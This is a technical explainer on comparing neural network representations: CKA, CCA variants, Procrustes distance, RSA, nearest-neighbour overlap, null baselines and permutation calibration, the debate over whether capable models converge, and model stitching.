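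Kornblith and colleagues accepted this because they considered scale informative. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, so it does not treat all linear transformations alike. They also found that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their large components as to a pair that match only in their small ones.

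### The layer-matching test

To choose between the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10, using the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the layer in the same position, which would happen about one time in ten by chance.

| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
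|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA (mean, mean squared) | 9.9%, 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Linear regression here means predicting one layer's activations from the other's and recording R², the share of variance explained. This result is the main reason CKA displaced CCA.

The gap was much smaller in a second test on transformers, where every measure did clearly better than guessing. All the transformer layers had the same width, while layer widths in image networks vary. This suggests the CCA-based measures failed on the image networks partly because the layer widths varied.

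The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. It checks only the order of the scores, so a measure can pick the right layer every time without providing a threshold above which two layers count as equivalent. Even unrelated representations can score well above zero.

### Distances, dissimilarity tables and neighbours

Procrustes distance asks how closely one set of points can be laid over another. After centring, it finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y nearest to X:

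d² = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

The last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which are the amounts by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes. Analysts usually divide each matrix by its overall size first, so that d² runs from 0 to 2 and uniform scaling has no effect. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, also lists a version without this step. That version makes sense when comparing a model with its compressed copy, where a change of scale could be a fault. Procrustes distance needs matrices of equal width, but the narrower one can be padded with columns of zeros.

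*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith et al., 2021) shows that Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. If a model is updated many times, the distance between its first and latest versions therefore can't exceed the sum of the distances between successive versions. The usual scores based on CCA and CKA don't guarantee such a limit. The paper also defines a family of distances with an adjustable parameter α. At α = 1 the distance ignores only rotations and reflections, as Procrustes distance does. At α = 0 the method first rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, and the cosine of the resulting angular distance is mean CCA.

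*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, with suitable normalisation, Procrustes distance sets upper and lower limits on the average difference between what decoders read from two representations. This average can be small even if one particular decoder gives very different results on the two.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each system, the analyst computes the dissimilarity, often the Euclidean distance, between the activation patterns for every pair of n inputs, and then correlates the two systems' lists of n(n − 1)/2 values. *Representational geometry* explains that RSA is attractive because it doesn't need a mapping between, say, the neurons of a brain region and the units of a model, which a direct comparison of activity would require.

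RSA with Euclidean distances ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. The traditional version uses Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the distances, so it also ignores any change that preserves that order. This is useful when the analyst trusts the ranking of the distances but not their sizes. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses Spearman's correlation, but *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses Pearson's, so two published RSA scores may not be comparable. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), a suitably centred form of RSA is equivalent to CKA.

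For networks A and B, Spearman's correlation is −0.87, because the two inputs that each network merges are the pair furthest apart in the other network's layer.

Mutual nearest neighbours is the most local of these measures. For each input i, find the k inputs with the closest representations in each model, and call these sets N_X(i) and N_Y(i). The score is the average overlap:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

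Neighbour overlap considers only which inputs are near which. It suits search engines that only retrieve the closest matches, and comparisons between very different models, such as one for images and one for text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applied neighbour overlap to 78 vision models and found that models that performed well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than models that performed badly. This gives some support to inferring similar representations from similar performance, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the geometry, because *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states that the trend is limited to neighbour overlap.

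The table gives the results for the XOR networks. Centring removes constant shifts in every case.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score as it was | Networks A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear transformation | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | the same, if the retained directions stay the same | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | uniform scaling of X; any invertible linear transformation of Y | 0.41 or 0.19 |
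| Linear regression (R²) | rotation and uniform scaling of the predicted layer; any invertible linear transformation of the other | 0.33 predicting A, 0.09 predicting B |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, reordering, uniform scaling | 0.04 |
| Procrustes d², equal sizes | as for CKA | 1.65 (0 is identical, 2 is the maximum) |
| RSA, Euclidean and Spearman | as for CKA, and anything that preserves the order of the distances | −0.87 |
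| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | anything that preserves each input's nearest neighbours | 0 |

If two layers of equal width have a mean CCA of exactly 1 on enough inputs, each is an invertible linear function of the other, so they hold the same information about those inputs. A CKA of exactly 1 means that the two layers are equal up to rotation and scale. Scores slightly below 1 are much harder to interpret.

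### A missing feature that hardly affects the score

Suppose that a layer of the reference model has two units and a layer of the candidate also has two:

- X = (10s, a)
- Y = (10s, b)

The quantities s, a and b vary independently across the inputs, each with a variance of 1. The models therefore share a feature with a variance of 100, and each has its own feature with a variance of 1. For example, s could represent the subject of a request, a whether the request is dangerous, and b whether it contains a date.

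Dividing by the number of inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while XᵀY has 100 and 0. So

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10000/10001 = 0.9999

The shared feature accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%. This passes SVCCA's 99% threshold, so SVCCA discards a and b, and the remaining correlation is 1.0. Mean CCA keeps both directions and averages their correlations, 1 and 0, to get 0.5. PWCCA weights them 10 and 1, for a score of 10/11, or 0.91.

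Regression from Y explains 99% of the variance in X as a whole, but none of the variance in a. If the reference model's head uses only a to decide whether to refuse a request, no head on the candidate's layer could reproduce its decisions. The two models would still have the same accuracy on a benchmark whose answers depend only on s.

The measured distance between X and Y depends strongly on the weighting. With the adjustable distance of Williams and colleagues, the angle between them is 8° at α = 1 and 60° at α = 0.

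Linear CKA can stay high even when the missing feature accounts for more than 1% of the variance. If the feature accounts for a share p of each layer's variance, and the models share the rest along a single direction, linear CKA is (1 − p)² / ((1 − p)² + p²). At p = 5%, CKA is 0.997. If the shared variance is spread equally over ten directions, CKA falls to 0.973, which many readers would still take for a close match.

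Trained networks show the same insensitivity. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with the smallest. For each measure, they found the point at which the layer's distance from the original exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random weights. Linear CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance crossed its threshold with about 85% of the components deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was 75%.

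Ding and colleagues found that PWCCA rated layer 7 of one BERT model as closer to every other layer of that model than to layer 7 of another. Giving small directions more weight lets a measure detect more losses, but also makes it more sensitive to differences caused by the random starting weights, so PWCCA isn't necessarily the better choice.

Kornblith and colleagues' analysis helps explain why CKA can be high between independently trained networks. In the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, which had 64 units, two networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, roughly one per class. These were mostly the directions with the greatest variance, so the other dimensions could differ with little effect on the CKA score.

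### Equally accurate features with unequal variance

This matters because variance is not a good guide to importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested variance as a guide by training networks to report several features of an input through separate outputs, so that every feature had the same role of determining one output.

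The simplest network in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd, an extension of XOR to four inputs. After training, the network predicted both features perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, while the network was learning the hard one.

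The weakly represented feature did control the output. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations with and without a feature and added multiples of it to the layer. This reversed the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the other, except when the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected from its smaller variance. When they instead kept only the two largest principal components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better.

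Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest came from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues give XOR as an example and describe two methods, which are essentially those of networks A and B. One detects each of the two unequal cases, and the other combines "at least one" with "not both". Different methods produce different patterns in the hidden layer, so a regression on the final answer misses some of the activity that produces it. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs.

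These biases make some models look too similar and others too different. In RSA, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained only on hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features instead. Two networks can therefore score as similar when one has lost a hard feature, or as different when both compute the same hard feature in different ways.

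Rarer features also take up less of the variance. When one easy feature was present in 50% of the training examples and another in 10%, the second took up less, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that adds 10 to a unit's activation on half of all inputs has a variance of 10² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. If it is present on one input in a thousand, its variance is about 0.1.

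Features that matter for safety are likely to be both hard to compute and rare. Recognising that an ordinary-looking request is one step of a dangerous plan takes more computation than recognising its language, and few requests are part of such a plan. If a fine-tuned or distilled model lost such a feature, CKA on ordinary text would probably change very little. This is an inference from experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, who used small networks and artificial features unrelated to refusal, honesty or danger.

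The bias isn't universal either. Image networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned shape most slowly. Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. Transformers did show the same general pattern, and features that came earlier in their output also took up more variance. So a feature's variance depends on many details of training and doesn't reliably indicate how important the feature is.

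A different measure can help in simple cases. If s, a and b each take only two values in the two-unit example, RSA gives 0.99 with Pearson's correlation but 0.80 with Spearman's, because ranks don't reflect how much larger the shared feature is. Neighbour overlap falls to about a half if k is the number of inputs that X represents identically. But these measures may lose this advantage in a layer with many strong features. Lampinen and colleagues tried t-SNE, a plotting method that also emphasises neighbours. It displayed the hard feature fairly well beside one easy feature, but the hard feature became difficult to find once there were enough easy ones. In their 2025 paper, they argue that ignoring variance altogether would introduce another bias, since most directions in such a layer have no effect on behaviour.

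For a feature that someone can name, a targeted comparison works better than an overall score. The analyst can choose inputs so that half have the feature, which maximizes its variance, and check how well it can be predicted from each model's layer. The choice of inputs alone would raise the variance in the earlier arithmetic from 0.1 to 25. Features that nobody has thought to name are harder to compare. To find the missing part of their hard feature, Lampinen and colleagues had to list all 16 patterns of the four binary inputs it depended on. Such a list is impractical for a model that reads ordinary text.

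## When a similarity score can be believed

A linear CKA of 0.80 can come from two closely matched layers or from two tables of unrelated random numbers. Even the two-unit layers that scored 0.9999 differed in a feature that could decide whether a model refuses a request. Two checks address these problems. The first is to measure the null baseline, which is the score unrelated representations would get under the same conditions. The second is to test whether the score changes when, and only when, a model's behaviour changes.

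### What unrelated representations score

CKA compares two tables of dot products between inputs. The diagonal of each table holds the dot product of every input's representation with itself. These values are positive in any model, so even unrelated tables agree there. The agreement matters most when layers are wide and inputs are few. For random vectors with d independent entries of variance 1, the dot product of a vector with itself is about d. The dot product of two different vectors is typically about √d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. With n inputs, the squared entries on the diagonal add up to about nd² and those off the diagonal to about n²d. Only the diagonal contributes to the overlap between unrelated tables, so

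CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d/(n + d).

For 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, this is 4,096/5,096, or 0.80. It drops to 0.29 with 10,000 inputs and falls below 0.05 at about 78,000.

Trained layers usually have a lower baseline, because most of their variance lies in a few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

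baseline = √(P_X × P_Y) / (n − 1)

Here P is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the variances along a layer's principal components divided by the sum of their squares. It measures the effective number of active directions. If both layers have a participation ratio of 50, the baseline with 1,000 inputs is 0.05, regardless of how many units they have. The baseline therefore differs from layer to layer, and a model whose activity is spread over more directions gets a higher CKA by chance.

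Width also inflates the scores of related representations. Suppose two layers of 4,096 units would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the calculation above gives about 0.85, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.80 of unrelated layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proved that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA in this setting approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value.

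Other measures have different baselines. For unrelated representations, mutual nearest neighbours has an expected score of k/(n − 1), which is 1.0% for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,000 inputs and doesn't depend on width. Gröger and colleagues found that RSA's baseline stays near zero, while the baseline for Procrustes similarity rises with width. When there are fewer inputs than units, mean CCA and PWCCA normally give every pair of layers a score of 1, because the correlations they both average are all 1.

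### Permutation calibration

Formulas like d/(n + d) depend on assumptions about the data. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the baseline from the activations themselves, by breaking the link between the rows of the two matrices:

1. Compute the similarity score s for the activation matrices X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in X is paired with a random input in Y, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
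3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list and sort it. For a 5% error rate and 200 shuffles, the threshold τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
4. Compute the p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores at or above s)/201.
5. Rescale the real score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1: calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

In the example with 4,096 units, τ is close to 0.80, so a raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.25, the true value. For CKA, 200 shuffles added about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

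A tiny p-value means that the two models respond to the same inputs in related ways, which is true of almost any two trained models. The calibrated score measures how strong the relation is. Calibration can't fix mean CCA or PWCCA when there are too few inputs, because shuffling then leaves their scores unchanged, and even two identical layers get a calibrated score of zero.

The procedure assumes the rows are interchangeable. If the matrix holds 50 tokens from each of 20 documents, two unrelated models may each give similar representations to tokens from the same document. Shuffling single rows would destroy this grouping and make the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the grouping, such as moving all of a document's rows together.

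Analysts often score every pair of layers from two models and report only the highest score. With 1,024 pairs, the highest score that arises by chance is well above the average chance score. In a simulation with random data, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum did not remove this inflation. To correct for it, they shuffle the inputs in the same way for all layers of the second model, recompute the scores for all pairs, and record the highest. They repeat this many times to set a threshold, then compare the real maximum with it.

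Debiased CKA is an alternative to calibration, but only for CKA scores. It leaves out the diagonals of the two tables and makes small corrections for centring. In the calculation above, this removes the nd² terms and leaves only the agreement between different inputs. Shi and colleagues proved that the average score over random pairings is then exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs. Gröger and colleagues found that debiased CKA closely matched their calibrated version. The debiased score can be slightly negative, which is harmless.

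Neither correction detects similarity that two networks have before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports a CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones. Even an untrained transformer can represent two sentences similarly if they share most of their words, and shuffling the inputs removes this similarity along with any that the models learned. Width may also have inflated the figure for untrained models. Scoring untrained copies of both models on the same inputs gives a second baseline, and the trained models' score should exceed it to support a claim of learned similarity.

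### Do capable models converge on one representation?

These corrections changed the answer to the widely discussed question of whether neural networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, converging on a shared statistical model of reality even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If a strong form of it were true, high capability would itself be evidence that two models' representations match.

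Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model processed the pictures and the language model processed the captions, so row i of each matrix came from the same picture-caption pair. Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* quotes Huh and colleagues as reporting a "very weak trend" with CKA.

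Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. At those ratios, random data would give baseline CKA scores from 0.16 to 0.89. Like Huh and colleagues, they took the highest score over all layer pairs, and they measured how strongly it correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
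|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but the tendency of global similarity to rise with capability largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which is that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

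Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute both halves of this conclusion in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap in neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the collection. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The capability trend also levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where recent language models were no closer to the vision model than the older trend predicted.

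This fall doesn't occur between models of the same kind. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Shi and colleagues also found almost no fall between copies of one small language model trained from different random weights. They argue that a fixed k tests finer distinctions as a collection grows, so overlaps from collections of different sizes are comparable only when k is the same fraction of the items.

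*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) questioned the contrast between local and global similarity. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a difference between their results could come from either property. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the n − 1 links that connect all n inputs with the least total length, and counts the links that the two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap still generally rose with capability.

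Next, You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%, and the trend with capability flattened. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

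Overlap between minimum spanning trees is weaker evidence for global convergence than it looks, because such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap. But they also found a weakness in the case against global convergence. When an analyst calibrates the highest score over all layers, the threshold depends on the layer with the largest participation ratio, and that ratio can grow with model size faster than the similarity does. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families tested.

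This result is fragile too. Normalising the activations differently changed the trend at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family from 0.70 to −1.00, and two of the four families had only three model sizes. The two groups also disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues found that its trend vanished after calibration across all their models, but Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06 within any one family. Whether global geometry converges remains an open question.

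The strongest case for convergence comes from a different kind of representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each of 1,456 words, the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to output that word, immediately or later. They compared these directions, rather than the activations that inputs produce, across 23 language models from five families. In late layers, debiased CKA between models from different families averaged 0.78, against 0.002 when they shuffled the words. With untrained layers beneath each model's trained output weights, it was 0.57, so training the layers accounts for a good part of the similarity.

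Murphy and Brostow then tested whether the shared geometry affects behaviour. They fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and applied it to 300 words left out of the fitting. They added each rotated direction to the second model's activations and measured how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. In late layers, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those produced by the second model's own direction for the same word. The best unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 0.78. The two independently trained language models therefore arrange common words in similar ways, and the arrangement has similar effects on their outputs.

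This is good evidence of convergence but weak evidence that one model can replace another. The test used single common words, averaged over contexts, so it would miss differences in how models handle rare or dangerous requests. Similarity also rose little above about one billion weights, although larger models are much more capable, so the score barely distinguishes weak models from strong ones. Directions rotated between language models and image classifiers trained without text had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

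Part of the disagreement over whether representations converge comes from how the hypothesis is stated. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that convergence can't be judged until we specify which differences are allowed. The same applies when one model is proposed as a replacement for another, because two language models can match closely in their broad categories and nearest neighbours but differ in the distances that an existing head uses.

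### Does the score follow behaviour?

Passing the null check means only that a similarity isn't due to chance. The two-unit layers with a CKA of 0.9999 pass it easily, even though each model lacks one of the other's features. The layers' participation ratio is 1.02, so with 1,000 inputs the baseline is about 0.001, and calibration barely changes the score.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed in 2021 that a similarity measure should be both sensitive and specific. A sensitive measure detects changes that affect what a model can do, and a specific one ignores changes that don't, such as a different random start. Their experiment with deleted components, described in the previous section, showed that these requirements conflict, since CKA was more specific and PWCCA was more sensitive.

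Ding and colleagues also turned the requirements into a test that can be applied to any measure. The analyst picks one of many versions of a model as the reference. For every other version, the analyst records its measured distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy on some task, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists. A useful measure should rank the versions by how differently they behave from the reference. To compare behaviour, Ding and colleagues used both the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on a layer and the models' accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. Procrustes distance, the oldest of the three measures, did surprisingly well overall, but in some settings none of them tracked behaviour.

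The *ReSi* benchmark extends this approach to more than 20 measures and to image, language and graph networks. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in outputs. The other four use networks whose relations are known from how the researchers trained them. In one, each group of networks trains on data with a different share of random labels. In another, the training data contain a misleading cue that predicts the answer more reliably for some groups than for others. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. No measure was best in all three domains, so a measure validated on image classifiers still needs testing on language models.

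*Convergence Without Understanding* finds that similarity between language models was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. An analyst who took high similarity as a sign of shared ability would wrongly conclude that the models reason well on these problems.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that CKA is sensitive to moving the representations of a subset of inputs, even when a linear head can still separate the classes just as easily. They also deliberately changed the CKA scores between a network's layers by training it further, with little effect on its behaviour.

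A single outlying input can make CKA misleading. Suppose a layer has 100 equally active directions across 1,000 inputs, and the representation of one input is moved very far along a direction that the head ignores. The network's outputs don't change, but the moved input now accounts for nearly all the variance, and the CKA between the old layer and the new one falls to about √100/1,000, or 0.01. Conversely, if the same input is an extreme outlier in two otherwise unrelated layers, their CKA is close to 1. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't expose this false match, because it separates the two outliers and gives a threshold near zero. A simple safeguard is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the longest activation vectors. RSA with ranks and mutual nearest neighbours are much less affected, since one input in 1,000 takes part in only 0.2% of the pairs.

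Changes that preserve function are also useful for testing measures other than similarity scores. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (November 2026), Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist used them to test metrics that rate a network's layers from the weights alone. The best known, alpha, describes how quickly the eigenvalues of a weight matrix fall off, and its proponents regard values from 2 to 6 as a sign of good training. The researchers trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 97%. Every layer's average alpha was in the recommended range.

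They then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. In many cases the network still performed well, especially when the reset layer was in the middle, but alpha moved far outside the range. Replacing a layer with new random weights often ruined accuracy, yet alpha stayed around 5 in a fair number of these networks. The ReLU rescaling described earlier can make some of the other metrics as large or small as desired without changing the network's function. These metrics rate single networks instead of comparing two, so the result doesn't bear directly on CKA. But a claim that two models match because their weight statistics match would have the same weakness.

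### The same outputs from different geometry

A low similarity score is also ambiguous. Braun, Grant and Saxe's linear networks, described earlier, still compute the same function when an invertible matrix stretches the hidden layer and the head undoes the stretch. Shi and colleagues tested whether training settles on one of these equivalent solutions when given enough data. They used a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input x to a few numbers, Ex, and reconstructs it as WEx.

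They proved that under an idealised form of gradient descent, the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW never changes during training. The random starting weights therefore determine how much the hidden layer is stretched, and more data can't change this. In their experiments with ordinary gradient descent, they counted two runs as matching if their CKA was at least 0.99. None of the 48 pairs matched at any sample size, nor did any of 500 pairs trained on the full data distribution. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, runs matched reliably from 4,096 training examples upward. Theiss and colleagues likewise found that small weights can single out one pattern of similarities.

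The effect was weaker in more realistic networks. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 pictures and compared the layer just before the output. Even without weight decay, all 96 pairs agreed on nearest neighbours, contrary to the researchers' registered prediction. Distances still differed more between runs than the outputs did, but weight decay removed this excess.

The training objective can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues analysed two common objectives for learning which items belong together. In their model, both learners eventually rank all the distances between inputs in the same order, but one of them compresses the large distances. Nearest neighbours and spanning trees then match exactly, while CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners receive. This compression doesn't explain the gap between existing vision and language models, because allowing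 for it accounted for only about 0.1% of the difference between their distances.

For models with nearly equal outputs, the counterexample of Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues is more troubling, because no linear map connects the two representations. Their proof concerns KL divergence, which gives little weight to differences among very small probabilities. They also define a distance between output distributions based on log probabilities, and prove that models close by that distance have similar representations in the final layer, though not necessarily in earlier ones. An analyst with access to the full output probabilities can therefore learn more about the final layer than from KL divergence alone.

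A low CKA between two models with matching outputs may reflect only different random initializations, so it is a reason to try a measure with broader invariances before rejecting the candidate.

### Which measure passes which check

The table combines these results with those of the previous section. Its second column covers raw scores with 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs. Permutation calibration corrects every failure in that column except those of mean CCA and PWCCA.

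| Measure | Low score for unrelated layers? | Registers the loss of a low-variance feature? | Stable between separately trained models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no, up to about 0.80 | poorly | yes, it matched 99.3% of layers |
| Debiased CKA | yes, 0 on average | poorly, since it weights directions as CKA does | much as CKA when inputs are plentiful |
| Mean CCA | no, every pair scores the same | yes, given enough inputs | no, it matched 1.4% of layers |
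| SVCCA | only if it keeps few directions | no, if the feature falls below the cut-off | no, it matched at most 15.1% |
| PWCCA | no, every pair scores the same | better than CKA or Procrustes | no |
| Procrustes | no, similarity rises with width | somewhat better than CKA | fairly, in the tests of Ding and colleagues |
| RSA with ranks | yes, about 0 | in simple layers | 0.94–0.98 for language models within picture categories |
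| Mutual nearest neighbours | yes, about 1% | in simple layers | overlap of 0.35–0.62 within one kind of data |

No measure does well in all three columns. For two independently trained models, debiased CKA and mutual nearest neighbours together describe the broad geometry fairly well, provided that both scores exceed those of untrained copies. For a compressed copy, whose units still correspond to those of the original, the best reference point is the score between the original and copies that have already passed behavioural tests. A developer worried about one ability can run Ding and colleagues' test using earlier versions of the model that are known to differ in that ability. If the measure doesn't rank those versions correctly, its score for a new candidate isn't evidence about the ability.

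## Joining one network's layers to another's

Analysts have to check similarity scores against behaviour because the scores leave out the head, the late layers that use the representation. Stitching includes the head by feeding the output of one network's early layers into another network's late layers and measuring how well the combination performs.

### The procedure

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the head is the receiver.

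1. Choose a layer in each network and freeze all the weights of both.
2. Insert a small trainable layer, the stitch, which converts the sender's representation into a vector of the width that the receiver's head expects. It is usually an affine map, s(z) = Wz + b. Image networks apply the same map at every position in the picture, and transformers apply it at every token.
3. Train only the stitch, usually on the labels of the receiver's task.
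4. Test the combined network on new items and compare it with the intact receiver.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty:

penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the receiver on its own

If the penalty is zero or negative, the receiver's head performs at least as well on that task with the sender's layers as with the receiver's own.

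The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues tested for this by stitching from an untrained network with random weights. The penalty was high, especially at late layers, so the stitch had not learned the task by itself in their experiments. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes the same control to measure unwanted learning by the stitch.

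Networks A and B, the two hand-made solutions to XOR, can be stitched in either direction with zero penalty, although the CKA between their layers is 0.04. A's head computes XOR as a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are A's hidden units, and B's head computes it as b₁ − 2b₂ from B's hidden units. When A is the sender, the stitch passes (a₁ + a₂, 0) to B's head, which then outputs a₁ + a₂. When B is the sender, the stitch passes (b₁ − 2b₂, 0) to A's head, which outputs b₁ − 2b₂.

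The stitched networks still differ from their receivers. For the input (1, 1), B's own layer produces (2, 1), but the stitch from A produces (0, 0), which happens to give the same output. For the input (½, ½), which is not in the benchmark, the network stitched from A to B outputs 0, as A does, while B outputs 1.

### Origins and the case for stitching

The method comes from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014). Training an image network twice on the same data produces different weights, and Lenc and Vedaldi wanted to know whether the resulting representations really differ. They called two representations equivalent if some map turns one into the other for every image. They focused on simple maps, because a complicated one exists whenever the first representation can be inverted to recover the image.

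That definition is about activations, but Lenc and Vedaldi trained their stitches to minimize classification error through the second network's head. A combined network, which they called a "Franken-CNN", passed if it classified as well as the originals. Many later studies kept this criterion, now known as task-loss matching.

Two groups revived the method independently in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues joined image networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. In one design, ResNet-20, the worst stitch, placed after the first layer, kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy, and most others kept nearly all of it. Wider networks stitched better. Pairs that stitched well could have quite different CKA scores.

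Bansal and colleagues tested whether all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Stitching together networks trained from different random weights added at most 3 percentage points of error, and at most 5 points when one network had learned from labels and the other mostly from unlabelled pictures. CKA scores for the latter pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

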